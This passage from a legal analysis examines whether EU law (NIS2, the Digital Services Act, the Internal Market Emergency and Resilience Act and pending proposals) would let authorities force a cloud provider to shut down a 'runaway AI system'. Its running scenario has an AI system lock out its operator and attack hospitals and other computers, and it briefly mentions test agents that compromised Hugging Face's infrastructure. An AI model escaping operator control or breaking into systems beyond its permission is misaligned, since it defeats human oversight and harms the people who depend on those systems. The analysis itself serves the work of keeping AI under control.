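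Ireland and Luxembourg are the most likely supervisors because Microsoft and Google sell cloud services in Europe through Irish companies, and Amazon does so through a company in Luxembourg. However, the companies may make their security decisions elsewhere. The July referral did not include Luxembourg, Germany or Finland.

In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), the Court of Justice held that national authorities may not rely on a directive against a private party before national law has implemented it. The Irish cyber agency therefore does not yet have the powers described in its guide to issue binding instructions, impose fines and ban people from management. Ireland does have regulations from 2018 under the first NIS Directive, which covered cloud companies. But that directive provided only for light supervision of them, after evidence that they had failed to meet its requirements, and the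 cloud company in the running case has broken no rule.

The directive allows other member states to step in when a company from outside the Union has no representative, but it has no similar rule for when the supervising state has no law. If Germany asked Ireland for help, Ireland could correctly reply that it lacked the competence to provide it.

A request from Ireland to Germany might get round this. The BSI has had its powers since the new German law took effect, and Article 26(5) would let it use them against the cloud company within the limits of an Irish request. The company would surely object that Ireland can't ask Germany to use a power that Ireland itself lacks. Germany could reply that it would be using its own power under its own law, and that the request only removes the jurisdictional obstacle. The article's wording supports Germany's reading, but it would be a fragile basis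 for an urgent order.

### What the January 2026 proposals would change

The amendments to NIS2 that the Commission proposed on 20 January 2026 would leave the three-step test for cloud and data-centre operators unchanged. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (2026) is meant to simplify the jurisdictional rules, but the main changes to them concern other companies. Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), airlines would fall under the jurisdiction of the state that licensed them, and the duty to name a representative would extend to every essential or important entity from outside the Union.

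The proposal would do more for cooperation between authorities. ENISA's registry would cover all essential and important entities and include their internet address ranges. Companies would have two weeks to report changes, whereas cloud companies now have three months. Under a new Article 37a, ENISA would help with requests for mutual assistance, assess cross-border risks every year and, where appropriate, recommend joint examination teams for particular companies. It could also take part in joint supervisory actions if the authorities concerned asked it to.

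ENISA could therefore help the German and Irish authorities contact each other and prepare, perhaps by agreeing in advance on what would justify closing an account. It could not give orders to a cloud company or force a reluctant authority to reply. The proposal does not add a reply deadline to Article 37.

Another amendment would limit what member states can add to the directive. Where the Commission has set detailed security requirements for a type of company, as it did for cloud and data-centre operators in 2024, national law could no longer add requirements of the same kind. A member state might then be unable to require cloud companies, as a security measure, to maintain a tested procedure for isolating dangerous customers. But the limit applies to companies' duties, so it probably wouldn't stop a state from explicitly empowering its authority to order a suspension.

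The Commission published a proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act on the same day. One part deals with suppliers that a foreign government might influence. It would let the Commission forbid certain types of NIS2 companies from using components from listed high-risk suppliers in their key systems. Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 mechanism to restrict high risk ICT suppliers* (2026) lists cloud computing among the sectors concerned. A supplier could be high-risk because of where it is established or because someone in a designated country has a "decisive influence" over it.

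The draft published by the Council of the European Union also contains an exceptional procedure. If the Commission has sufficient reason to consider that components from one foreign or foreign-controlled company pose a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states, it must consult the member states without delay. It can then ban the components by implementing act. The supplier has a right to be heard, though the Commission can expedite this step in some cases.

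National authorities would enforce these bans and could order a company to stop activities that infringe the regulation. Using components from a listed supplier could bring a fine of up to 7% of the group's worldwide turnover. Breaches of lesser duties, which the law firm Gleiss Lutz says include transparency towards the authorities, would carry maximum fines of 1% or 2%. The draft sets no ceiling for breaching an exceptional ban on a single company, which seems to leave that penalty to the member states.

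Even the exceptional procedure would do little in this report's example of a runaway AI system. It restricts what a cloud company may build into its own systems, but the runaway AI is a customer's program running on those systems. The danger is also unrelated to foreign ownership. And the remedy is usually slow. The draft allows up to 36 months to remove high-risk components from mobile networks, and national governments want that deadline to be more flexible, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

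Neither proposal has become law. In late November 2026, member states reportedly dropped the plan to designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks because they feared Chinese retaliation (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act*, 2026). Regulators would instead focus on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment (Kitson, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*, 2026). The Council and Parliament still have to agree on a final text. Once the NIS2 amendments enter into force, member states would have twelve months to write them into national law. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency until the end of December, has been chairing the Council's work on the amendments, although it was late to implement the directive.

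### The fear of a foreign kill switch

European legislators have worried more about a foreign actor stopping a cloud service than about being unable to stop one themselves. According to the European Commission, EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act responds partly to this fear of a foreign "kill switch".

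The Act would set common, auditable criteria for how free a cloud service is from foreign control, and a service could gain formal recognition at one of several levels of assurance. Member states would then assess which public functions need which level, so an agency handling disaster response might have to use a service that a foreign government could not easily cut off. The Act would steer public purchasing towards such services, but these purchasing rules would not force private companies to leave American clouds.

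The crisis measures that the European Commission highlights are all meant to keep services running. The proposed Act aims to expand data-centre capacity and make cloud supply more resilient. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal also lists common procurement and initiatives to support cloud and AI development. None of these measures includes a power to make a provider suspend a service. Parliament and the Council would have to adopt the Act jointly before it could take effect.

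If the Act succeeded, it might still make a European suspension order easier to carry out. A provider whose owners, managers and engineers are all in the Union can't claim that a foreign parent forbids it to comply. At present, the American government may be the one best placed to stop a service that Europeans use.

Perez describes a June 2026 order from the US Commerce Department that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, cutting off users in Europe. The order covered only foreign nationals' access, but Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. Even if it could have, most European users would have lost access, because almost all of them are foreign nationals under American law. The department didn't need any European authority's consent, because the company that controlled the models was in the United States.

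The order did not test whether Washington could make a cloud company close a customer's account in Finland. But a US-owned cloud company could face the same kind of pressure if American law provides grounds for it. The parent company could tell its engineers to close the account, and the machines in Finland would stop running the AI system without any request to Dublin.

European authorities have their own leverage over the company. NIS2 applies to cloud companies that provide services in the Union, whoever owns them, and its fines depend on the whole group's turnover. The company also has European offices, data centres and customers that it wouldn't want to lose. Once Ireland has its law, an instruction to the company in Dublin would be as valid as one to an Irish-owned company.

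Whether the Dublin office could carry out the order depends on who has the access rights needed to close the account. If only engineers in the United States have them, the Irish company would have to ask its parent, and an American order to keep the account open would put the two governments in conflict. The Irish authority could fine the company for refusing, if Irish law provided for that. To stop the machines without the parent's help, the Irish authority would have to ask the German and Finnish authorities to send someone to disconnect them, which they could do only if their own laws allowed it.

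## Does the Digital Services Act's crisis mechanism reach cloud providers?

The Digital Services Act avoids the problem that NIS2 has in Ireland because it is a regulation, which binds companies without a national law. It also lets the Commission give orders directly to the largest online services. But the "Crisis response mechanism" in Article 36 covers only very large online platforms and search engines, so it does not reach companies that rent out servers. The services it covers are those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union and that the Commission has designated. The Commission designated one AI chatbot, ChatGPT, in August 2026. The Act's separate power to block access to a service does cover cloud hosts, but only if they have broken the Act's rules, and only after a long procedure.

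### From a crisis to a decision

Under Article 36, as printed in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), a crisis exists when "extraordinary circumstances" seriously threaten public security or public health across the Union or a significant part of it. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives armed conflicts, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. These are only examples, so a runaway AI system could still count. A system that was disabling hospitals in several countries would very likely qualify, but one that had only locked out its operator probably wouldn't.

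The Commission can start the mechanism only if the European Board for Digital Services recommends it. The Board consists of the national regulators for the Act, known as Digital Services Coordinators. Each member state has one vote and a simple majority is enough, according to *The DSA's crisis approach*, an analysis by the DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam. The Board meets in person about every two months, but its *Annual Work Plan* also provides for online meetings when necessary, so a vote within a day or two is conceivable.

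The Commission may then adopt a decision that requires one or more providers to do any of the following:

1. Assess whether, and how, their services contribute significantly to the threat or are likely to.
2. Identify and apply measures to prevent, eliminate or limit that contribution.
3. Report to the Commission by a set date or at regular intervals.

Suppose the AI system in the running case was posting thousands of fake evacuation notices on a social network. A decision addressed to the network could require it to determine how its recommendation system was spreading the notices, act to reduce the spread, and report every week. The AI system would lose much of its audience but would still be running in Germany and Finland.

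The required actions must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and they can last no more than three months. The Commission can extend this period by up to three months on the Board's recommendation, but the wording is unclear on whether it can do so more than once. The Commission must publish the decision and report to the Board at least monthly on how the provider is applying it.

### The provider chooses the measures

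Article 36(5) leaves the choice of specific measures to the provider. If the Commission thinks the measures are ineffective or disproportionate, it can discuss them with the provider and, after consulting the Board, require a review. The provider still chooses the measures after the review. DSA Observatory concludes that platforms formally make the final decision, though it expects the Commission to influence them "behind the scenes".

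The Commission cannot order a platform to impose a particular restriction. On the Board's recommendation, however, it can revoke its decision and require the platform to stop applying the measures the platform had put in place, including any restrictions.

A provider that ignored a crisis decision altogether would risk a larger fine than under NIS2. The maximum is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or EUR 6 billion for a group with a turnover of EUR 100 billion. The Commission can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for the same group comes to

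EUR 100 billion ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ EUR 13.7 million per day.

Neither penalty comes quickly. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 14 days for a reply, and adopt a formal decision of non-compliance. It can use daily penalties to enforce that decision, but Article 76 doesn't list the original crisis decision among those it can enforce this way. The provider must also draw up an action plan. The Board then has a month to give an opinion on the plan, and the Commission has another month to decide whether it is sufficient. If the provider resists, this process could take up most of a three-month crisis.

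### A mechanism written during a war

The Commission's original proposal contained only voluntary crisis protocols. According to DSA Observatory, negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission added the binding mechanism in March 2022 in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Council had just banned two Russian state broadcasters under its sanctions powers, which a later section covers, and the Commission wanted the power to require more of the platforms in a crisis.

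In April 2022, 38 civil society organisations objected that the draft would let the Commission "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency", based on a vague definition and with no time limit. They feared that it could restrict what people read and post for years, until somebody challenged it in court.

The final text met two of these objections by requiring the Board's recommendation and adding the three-month limit. It still defines a crisis in one sentence. DSA Observatory argues that this definition sets a low threshold because it covers threats as well as harm that has already occurred. In December 2022, ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* called on the Commission to clarify whether a crisis under the Act amounts to a "state of emergency" in international human rights law. It also recommended a fast way for civil society groups to alert platforms to wrongly removed posts.

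The critics had good reason to worry about speech, since a platform under pressure from the Commission in wartime may well remove lawful posts. The mechanism is poorly suited to a runaway AI system partly because its drafters and opponents were arguing about what platforms show to the public.

The Commission appears never to have used Article 36. It must publish any such decision, and none was known as of early December 2026. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission responded with *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023), a non-binding text on coordinating responses to incidents. The Commission could hardly have used the mechanism then, because member states had until February 2024 to name the regulators who sit on the Board.

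The Act kept the voluntary protocols as Article 48. Platforms and search engines that join one might agree to display official information prominently, name a crisis contact, or put more resources into handling notices and complaints. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing a "DSA incidents and crisis protocol" with the Board for major cases of information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The Board's work plan to the end of 2026 includes coordinating responses to incidents and helping national regulators set up their own protocols, but its priorities don't mention a Union-wide one. No adopted text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and a protocol on information manipulation would not give anyone a reason to shut down servers.

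### Why a cloud host is not a platform

The Act regulates "intermediary services", which carry or store other people's information. One kind is hosting, which the Act defines as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. An online platform is a hosting service that also distributes the information to the public. Only online platforms and search engines can be designated "very large".

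Recital 29 of the preamble gives cloud computing as an example of hosting, though the classification of a particular service depends on its technical functions. Under Recital 13, a cloud service isn't normally a platform as well, because a service that acts as infrastructure for somebody else's app, website or platform is not considered to disseminate to the public what it stores or processes. If a social network runs on rented servers, the network is the platform and the cloud company is only its host, however many people use the network.

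This recital fits Article 3's definition of a platform, so a court would have little reason to depart from it. A cloud product with a substantial public file-sharing feature might count as a platform, but even then the Commission would be interested in the sharing, not the computing that other customers rent.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft run designated services alongside their cloud businesses, but this also makes little difference, because the Commission designates a particular service, such as Amazon's shop or Google's search engine. There is a weak argument that a decision addressed to the owner of a designated service could also cover its cloud, since Article 36 refers to providers and "their services". But the surrounding articles are about risks from the designated service, and the cloud business often belongs to a separate company in the group.

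Colocation is probably outside the Act altogether, because an intermediary service must be an information society service, which colocation probably isn't.

### What ChatGPT's designation changed

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) describes it as the first AI chatbot to come under the Act. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms on the same day. The three designations brought the number of very large services to 28, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

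The designation depends on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the Union, about three and a half times the threshold. The Act defines a search engine as a service that can search "in principle, all websites", and ChatGPT can now do that. But many people use the chatbot without searching the web, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the two functions. They compare it to Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its messaging service. It is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks even without a separate designation.

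OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Article 36 is in the same section of the Act as those duties, and that section's obligations start to apply when the four months end. The Commission therefore probably couldn't yet bind OpenAI with a crisis decision in early December 2026.

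The designation applies to OpenAI as the provider of ChatGPT, not to the companies whose data centres run it. It also depends on how many people use a service, which is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI system is. The system in the running case may have no public users, in which case the Commission couldn't designate it, however capable it was.

### Could the Commission switch the chatbot off?

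Once the duties apply, the Commission could argue that OpenAI must take far-reaching measures. Measures under Article 36 must be "effective", can aim to "eliminate" the service's contribution to a threat, and can include changing its features or functioning. If terrorists were using ChatGPT to plan a series of attacks and OpenAI couldn't find a reliable way to make it refuse them, suspending the chatbot in the Union might be the only effective measure. The Commission could then argue that OpenAI was breaching the crisis decision by choosing anything less.

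The argument for a narrower reading is stronger. Paragraph 5 leaves the choice of measures to the provider, with no exception for bad choices. The preamble's examples are all adjustments to a working service, such as changes to content moderation, algorithms, advertising or interface design. The legislators also put the power to block a whole service in a different article, which involves a court and sets many conditions. They would have had little reason to do so if the Commission could get the same result with a crisis decision. OpenAI could choose to suspend ChatGPT in response to a crisis decision, and the Commission could press it to disable web search or block certain kinds of answer. But the Commission probably could not lawfully order OpenAI to suspend the chatbot under Article 36.

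Article 70 might be more useful to the Commission, although it isn't a crisis power. It allows interim measures against a designated service when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to its users. The Commission chooses the measure and can enforce it directly with daily penalties. In April 2024 the Commission announced that it intended to use this power to suspend a TikTok Lite programme that rewarded people for watching videos, and TikTok itself suspended the programme two days later. This suggests the Commission believes it can stop a feature, but nobody has tested whether it could stop a whole service this way. The Commission would also need to have opened proceedings and made a prima facie finding that the provider had infringed the Act, for instance by failing to deal with a known risk.

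None of these powers covers training. The Act applies to intermediary services offered to people and companies in the Union, and a training run isn't offered to anybody. But Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a risk assessment can look at how a model is designed and used, from its training data to the ranking of its outputs. The Commission could therefore ask OpenAI about the training of the model behind its search engine, and perhaps press for changes to that model, but it couldn't use the Act to halt the training of the next one.

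Internal use is outside the Act for the same reason. The OpenAI agents that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 were being tested and weren't part of a public service. Even if OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the Union, its servers could still be used for other work. A later section covers the Commission's separate powers over AI models.

### A court order to block access

The Act's most explicit stopping power is in Article 51(3). It covers every intermediary service, including cloud hosting, and it belongs to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the provider has its main establishment. The coordinator has to go through several steps:

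1. It uses up its other powers under Article 51 to end an infringement of the Act, which include cessation orders, fines and daily penalties. The infringement must still be causing serious harm that no other power under Union or national law could avoid.
2. It requires the company's management to examine the situation, adopt an action plan and carry it out.
3. If that fails, and the infringement entails a criminal offence that threatens people's life or safety, it invites interested parties to comment for at least two weeks.
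4. It asks a court to temporarily restrict users' access to the service or, only if that isn't technically feasible, to the online interface where the infringement takes place.

The restriction lasts four weeks. The court can let the coordinator extend it four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions set by the court.

For designated services, Article 82 lets the Commission ask the coordinator to start this procedure. The Commission must first exhaust its own powers and give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. The coordinator can then skip its own two-week consultation. OpenAI provides ChatGPT in Europe through an Irish company, so a request to block the chatbot would go to the Irish media regulator and then to an Irish court. The court decides whether to restrict access, but it can't contradict a decision the Commission has already adopted on the same matter.

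In the running case, this procedure would fail at the first step because the cloud company must itself have infringed the Act, and renting servers to a dangerous customer is not an infringement. Article 8 rules out any general obligation on hosts to monitor what their customers store. Article 18 does require hosts to alert the police or courts if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening somebody's life or safety. A cloud company that failed to do so would infringe the Act, but the natural remedy would be to make it report.

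Another problem is that a court order would restrict the access of "recipients of the service", which for a cloud service means its customers. Thousands of businesses could lose access to their own systems while the machines kept running. If the AI system's operator was still trying to regain control through its account, the order might lock the operator out too.

Article 51(2) gives coordinators a faster option. They can adopt interim measures, or ask a court for them, "to avoid the risk of serious harm", without first exhausting their other powers. This is probably the closest the Act comes to an emergency power over a cloud host. But Article 51(5), in the text that EU Monitor reproduces, ties all these measures to an actual or suspected infringement, so a coordinator couldn't use them against a cloud company it had no reason to suspect of breaking the Act.

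### Room for national orders

The Act leaves more scope for orders under other laws. Article 6 protects hosts from liability for what their customers store, as long as they don't know it is illegal or act quickly once they do. It also preserves the power of national courts and authorities to require a host to end or prevent an infringement. Article 9 sets out what an order against illegal content must contain, including its legal basis, the reasons, and enough information to find the material. The host must then report what it has done. According to Recital 31, the Act doesn't itself provide the legal basis for such an order, so an authority has to find one in another law.

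"Illegal content" covers any information that breaks Union or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Stolen passwords on the AI system's rented servers could well qualify, and so could malicious code it was using to break into other computers. It is harder to say whether the AI system's own program would qualify, since the program may be legal even if what it is doing is illegal.

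These orders also avoid part of the jurisdiction problem that arises under NIS2. According to recital 38, an order about specific items of illegal content doesn't in principle restrict a provider's freedom to offer services across borders. An authority can therefore send one to a host in another member state without following the e-Commerce Directive's procedure for restricting foreign online services. A German court with a basis in German law could order the cloud company in Ireland to delete particular files from its servers in Frankfurt. An order to close the whole account would go beyond specific items, so the court might have to follow the Directive's procedure.

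Under recital 36, even the narrower order should in principle apply only within the issuing state, unless the illegality derives directly from Union law or the rights at stake require a wider scope. The German court's order might therefore require the provider to remove the files in Frankfurt but not identical ones on the servers in Finland.

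## Can the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be used to stop a service?

The *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) can cover cloud services, unlike the crisis mechanism in the Digital Services Act. But it gives nobody the power to order a service to stop, because its purpose is to keep goods, services and people moving between member states in a crisis. The Commission can ask companies for information and goods, and a company can refuse to supply the goods. The Act could even hinder a shutdown. After the Council has declared an emergency, Article 21 forbids member states to respond with certain restrictions on cross-border services, and switching off a large data centre could be one.

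The Act is a response to the COVID-19 pandemic, when member states imposed export bans and travel restrictions on one another with little coordination. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 as the Single Market Emergency Instrument. It has applied since 29 May 2026.

### From a crisis to a declared emergency

Article 3 defines a crisis as an "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event, natural or man-made, that has or may have a severe negative impact on the internal market and that disrupts free movement or supply chains. Recital 7 lists large-scale cyber attacks as an example, along with forest fires and earthquakes. The Council of the EU's *Single market emergency instrument* also lists "security concerns" among the kinds of crisis. An AI system that was disabling ports and freight companies across Europe could therefore cause a crisis, but one that had only locked out its operator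 would not, because trade between member states would continue.

The Council can activate one of two modes. Vigilance mode is for a threat that could grow into an emergency within six months. The Council lists the goods and services of critical importance, and national authorities monitor their supply chains, partly by asking companies for information. Answering is voluntary, so a cloud company could ignore the request.

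Emergency mode is for a crisis that is already severely disrupting the internal market. The Commission and the Council need concrete and reliable evidence of an obstacle to free movement that affects at least one sector of vital societal functions or economic activities. They also consider how many people rely on the disrupted sector, whether substitutes exist, and whether the affected companies have failed to find a solution themselves. The Council can activate emergency mode without first activating vigilance mode.

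Several bodies must act before the Commission can use its strongest powers:

1. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, on which every member state has a representative, gives the Commission its opinion.
2. The Commission proposes emergency mode to the Council.
3. The Council activates the mode for at most six months and, where applicable, adopts a list of crisis-relevant goods and services.
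4. The Commission adopts an implementing act that applies a particular measure to particular items on the list.

The Act doesn't specify how the Council votes. Moberg concludes in *Internal Market Emergency* (2025) that the usual qualified majority applies, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The Council can extend either mode by up to six months at a time. The Act doesn't limit the number of extensions or set deadlines for the four steps. Governments could perhaps complete the steps in a few days, but the procedure suits a shortage that develops over weeks better than an AI system that can do damage within hours.

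It is also uncertain whether attacks by an AI system would justify emergency mode. If they disrupted supply chains without severely disrupting free movement, they would count only if member states had responded, or were likely to respond, with "divergent national measures". Moberg thinks this condition will rarely exclude a disruption, because governments almost always react differently from one another. The Act doesn't define an "internal market emergency", but Moberg infers from its text and history that such an emergency mainly harms the market and that member states' own crisis measures are its most likely cause. If Germany switched off a cloud region while Finland left its data centres running, the resulting confusion could help to justify emergency mode.

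The Council appears not to have activated either mode by early December 2026. Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force* reported that the Board would first meet on 4 June, to discuss supply chains affected by events in the Middle East. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July fell far short of the threshold, because it disrupted only one company's infrastructure and ended within days. The Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026) reports that internal market ministers debated industrial policy, public procurement and better regulation when they met on 3 December.

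### What the Commission can ask of a company

Suppose the AI system in the running case has caused enough disruption for the Council to declare an emergency. The Council could put cloud services on the list if it considered them essential for responding to the crisis and indispensable to vital social or economic activities. If it did, the cloud company in Ireland would be a "relevant economic operator", and the Commission could send it an information request under Article 27.

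The Commission must first ask the company to provide the information voluntarily. If the company doesn't reply or its reply is insufficient, the Commission can adopt an implementing act and then a decision addressed to the company, which must provide the information or explain why it can't. The deadline can be up to 20 working days, and the company can ask for one extension. It can also refuse if processing the request could significantly disrupt its operations. The Act sets no fine for a company that doesn't reply.

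The questions would do little to help find the AI system. The Commission can ask about production capacity, stocks and expected output of listed goods, and about disruptions or shortages in the supply chains of listed goods and services. It could ask the cloud company whether it was running short of servers, but not which customer controlled the account being used to attack other companies.

Under Article 29, the Commission can in exceptional situations send a company a priority-rated request, which asks it to put the production or supply of certain crisis-relevant goods ahead of its other work. There must be a severe and persistent shortage that the Act's other measures can't solve, and the Commission must explicitly tell the company that it is free to refuse. If the company accepts, the Commission sets the quantity and the deadline in an implementing act. A company that then fails to deliver,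 intentionally or through gross negligence, risks a fine of up to EUR 100,000, or up to EUR 25,000 if it is a small or medium-sized business.

The power in Article 29 covers goods but not services. The Commission could ask a manufacturer to deliver servers to hospitals first, but it couldn't use the article to ask a cloud company to reserve computing capacity for them. If the article did cover services, such a request might displace the AI system indirectly, because its machines could go to somebody else. Even then, the company could refuse or make room by moving a different customer.

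A cloud company that closed a customer's account couldn't rely on the liability protection in Article 29, which covers only companies supplying goods at the Commission's request. Those companies aren't liable for breaking other contracts, as long as the law of a member state governs the contracts and the breach was necessary to give the request priority. Similar protection for cloud companies would remove much of the fear of being sued that might make them hesitate to close an account.

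The Commission's other powers would be more useful for responding to a shutdown than for ordering one. It can recommend that member states share scarce services or help providers expand, and it can buy or rent services on behalf of several member states. If Germany switched off a data centre, the Commission might rent capacity elsewhere for the hospitals that depended on it. Under Article 10, it can encourage companies to draw up crisis protocols. Cloud companies could use one to agree on how to isolate a dangerous account, although the protocols are meant for declared emergencies and no company has to join.

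The Act also doesn't apply to semiconductors, energy products, electricity, financial services or defence-related products. The Council therefore can't list AI chips or the electricity that powers them as crisis-relevant goods. A finished server is probably not a "semiconductor", so the Council could still list servers. The Chips Act, a separate law, allows binding orders for chips, but these are also orders to supply something.

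### The compulsory orders in the 2022 proposal

The Commission originally wanted more power over companies. Under Article 27 of its proposal, printed in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)459* (2022), it would first have invited a company to prioritise certain orders. If the company declined, the Commission could, in exceptional circumstances, have required it to accept the orders or explain within 10 days why this was not possible or appropriate. Acceptable reasons included too little production capacity and a serious risk of particular hardship or economic burden.

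The proposed fines were also much larger. A company that gave no explanation risked up to EUR 200,000, as did one that failed to answer a mandatory information request. If a company accepted an order and then didn't carry it out, the fine could reach 1% of its average daily turnover for each working day of delay. For a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion, this comes to

EUR 100 billion ÷ 365 × 0.01 ≈ EUR 2.7 million per working day,

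up to a total of EUR 1 billion. Under the final Act, the same company would pay at most EUR 100,000.

These compulsory orders were among the most criticised parts of the proposal. *Single Market Emergency Instrument*, a 2023 article by economists, objected to its "dirigiste interventions" in the market but saw some value in better coordination and information exchange between governments. Somssich (2025), in *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, counts the power to instruct companies without their consent among the proposal's "most problematic provisions". A company with a good reason could have declined an order, but the Commission could have published the company's explanation, and few companies would want to explain publicly why they put other customers first in a crisis.

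The preamble to the final Act suggests why the legislators changed course. It refers to "due respect for the role of economic operators in crisis management", and allows emergency measures only if companies can't provide a solution voluntarily within a reasonable time. The legislators also made the Council, instead of the Commission, responsible for deciding whether to activate vigilance mode and which goods and services to list as crisis-relevant.

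Restoring the compulsory orders wouldn't create a power to stop a service, because they also covered only the production or supply of goods. The debate was about how strongly the Commission could press companies to supply goods, and the proposal included no equivalent power to make them stop.

Scholars disagree more about whether the final Act will be useful than about whether it is too strong. Somssich finds that the Act seems fit for purpose because it tries to deal with all the problems the internal market had during the pandemic, but asks whether it will be flexible enough for other kinds of crisis. A runaway AI system would test that flexibility, because the Act's tools deal mainly with shortages.

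Luxembourg refused to support the Act for partly similar reasons. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Luxembourg government called the scope very broad and unclear and the procedures bureaucratic. It argued that the Act would treat the symptoms of national restrictions rather than their causes, and might encourage governments to impose more of them. But it supported a blacklist of practices that member states may not use in an emergency. The blacklist, in Article 21, is the part of the Act most likely to matter to a government considering a shutdown.

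### When a German shutdown would break Article 21

Suppose Germany decides to switch off the cloud company's entire Frankfurt region because the AI system has spread to too many accounts for officials to isolate it. Businesses in France and the Netherlands also use the region. The Council has declared an emergency and listed cloud services as crisis-relevant.

Article 21(c) forbids member states to restrict the cross-border provision or receipt of services where this disrupts the supply of crisis-relevant goods or services, or creates or worsens a shortage of them. Switching off the region would cut off French and Dutch customers from an Irish company's service. If other data centres couldn't take over the work quickly, it would also make cloud services scarcer. Point (c) could apply even if Germany treated German and foreign customers alike, because it depends on the effects of a restriction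 and doesn't require discrimination.

Closing a single account would be much safer legally. It wouldn't cause a shortage of cloud services and would free some machines for other customers. It would be riskier if other people's supplies depended on the account. For example, if the account also ran the ordering system for waterworks parts, and the Council had listed those parts, closing it could disrupt their supply chain. For the same reason, Germany might break Article 21 by shutting down a data centre even if the Council hadn't listed cloud services.

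If Germany kept the region running for German hospitals but disconnected all foreign customers, it would in effect be banning the export of a crisis-relevant service, which point (b) forbids even if no shortage follows. Point (a) forbids any measure without a time limit, including an order that applies "until further notice", so the government would do better to set an end date and renew the order if necessary.

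The Treaty normally lets a member state restrict free movement for reasons such as public security if the restriction is proportionate, but Article 21 contains no such exception. According to Recital 43, the measures it forbids are "manifestly disproportionate", and courts should assess them under the Act rather than the Treaty. Germany therefore couldn't defend a forbidden shutdown simply by proving it was necessary. Moberg notes that Article 114(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets states ask to keep national rules that depart from harmonised EU law, and that the proposal didn't address how this right fits with Article 21.

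### How Germany could defend the shutdown

Germany's simplest defence would be that it acted before emergency mode was active, since Article 21 applies only while it is. If officials switched off the region on the first night, before the Council had met, only the ordinary rules on free movement would apply. The Act also tells member states to refrain from "introducing" forbidden measures, which suggests that Article 21 doesn't cover a shutdown already under way when the Council declares the emergency. If the shutdown counted as a response to the emergency, Article 20 would still require Germany to end it as soon as it was no longer justified or proportionate.

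Germany could also argue that it was responding to the AI system and not to an internal market emergency. Article 21 applies during emergency mode "and when responding to an internal market emergency". Moberg leans towards reading these as two conditions that must both be met. He adds that a government could then claim that its measure addressed a different emergency on its own territory, and that accepting such claims would make the Act "toothless". A court would probably reject the argument, because almost every government that restricts trade in a crisis is responding to the underlying danger, such as a virus or a flood. Moberg doesn't think the scenario very likely.

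The strongest defence is Article 2(6), under which the Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security or their power to safeguard essential state functions, including maintaining law and order. This limits the whole Act, including Article 21. If the AI system were attacking German power stations or military networks, Germany would have a good argument that the shutdown protected national security and that Article 21 did not apply.

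At least one government, Estonia's, has read Article 2(6) broadly. In a statement that the Council of the EU circulated before the vote in September 2024, Estonia said it understood the provision, together with the national security reservation in the EU Treaty, to exempt strategic reserves and national stockpiles from the Act. It worried that the ban on export restrictions might otherwise cover goods it had stored for a crisis. The statement doesn't bind the Court of Justice, but it shows that Germany wouldn't be alone in treating Article 2(6) as a real limit on Article 21.

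The reference to law and order is harder to apply. Breaking into computers is a crime, so stopping an AI system that does so could count as maintaining law and order. But governments could say the same of many of their pandemic restrictions, and Article 21 would achieve little if that were enough. A court would probably want evidence of a serious threat to the state or to public order, and might ask whether Germany could have dealt with it by closing fewer accounts. A later section covers the general scope of the national security reservation.

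Germany would face little immediate resistance from the Commission. The 2022 proposal would have made member states notify the Commission of draft measures restricting services and wait 10 days before adopting them, except in urgent cases. The Commission could then have ordered a state to abolish a measure that clearly broke EU law. The proposal would also have stopped states from banning types of services unless the nature of the crisis required it. None of these rules is in the final Act, which requires notification only of restrictions on the movement of people. To challenge the shutdown, the Commission would have to bring an ordinary infringement case. Because the Act is a regulation, the cloud company or one of its customers could also rely on Article 21 in a German court, which could act much sooner.

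If governments agreed that a shutdown was necessary, the Council could amend its list, on a proposal from the Commission, so that the Act no longer protected the service. It could remove cloud services from the list or narrow the entry to exclude the affected region. Germany couldn't do this alone. The amendment would also resolve only part of the conflict, because the shutdown might still disrupt the supply of other listed goods.

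## What could the Chips Act's crisis toolbox do to a data centre?

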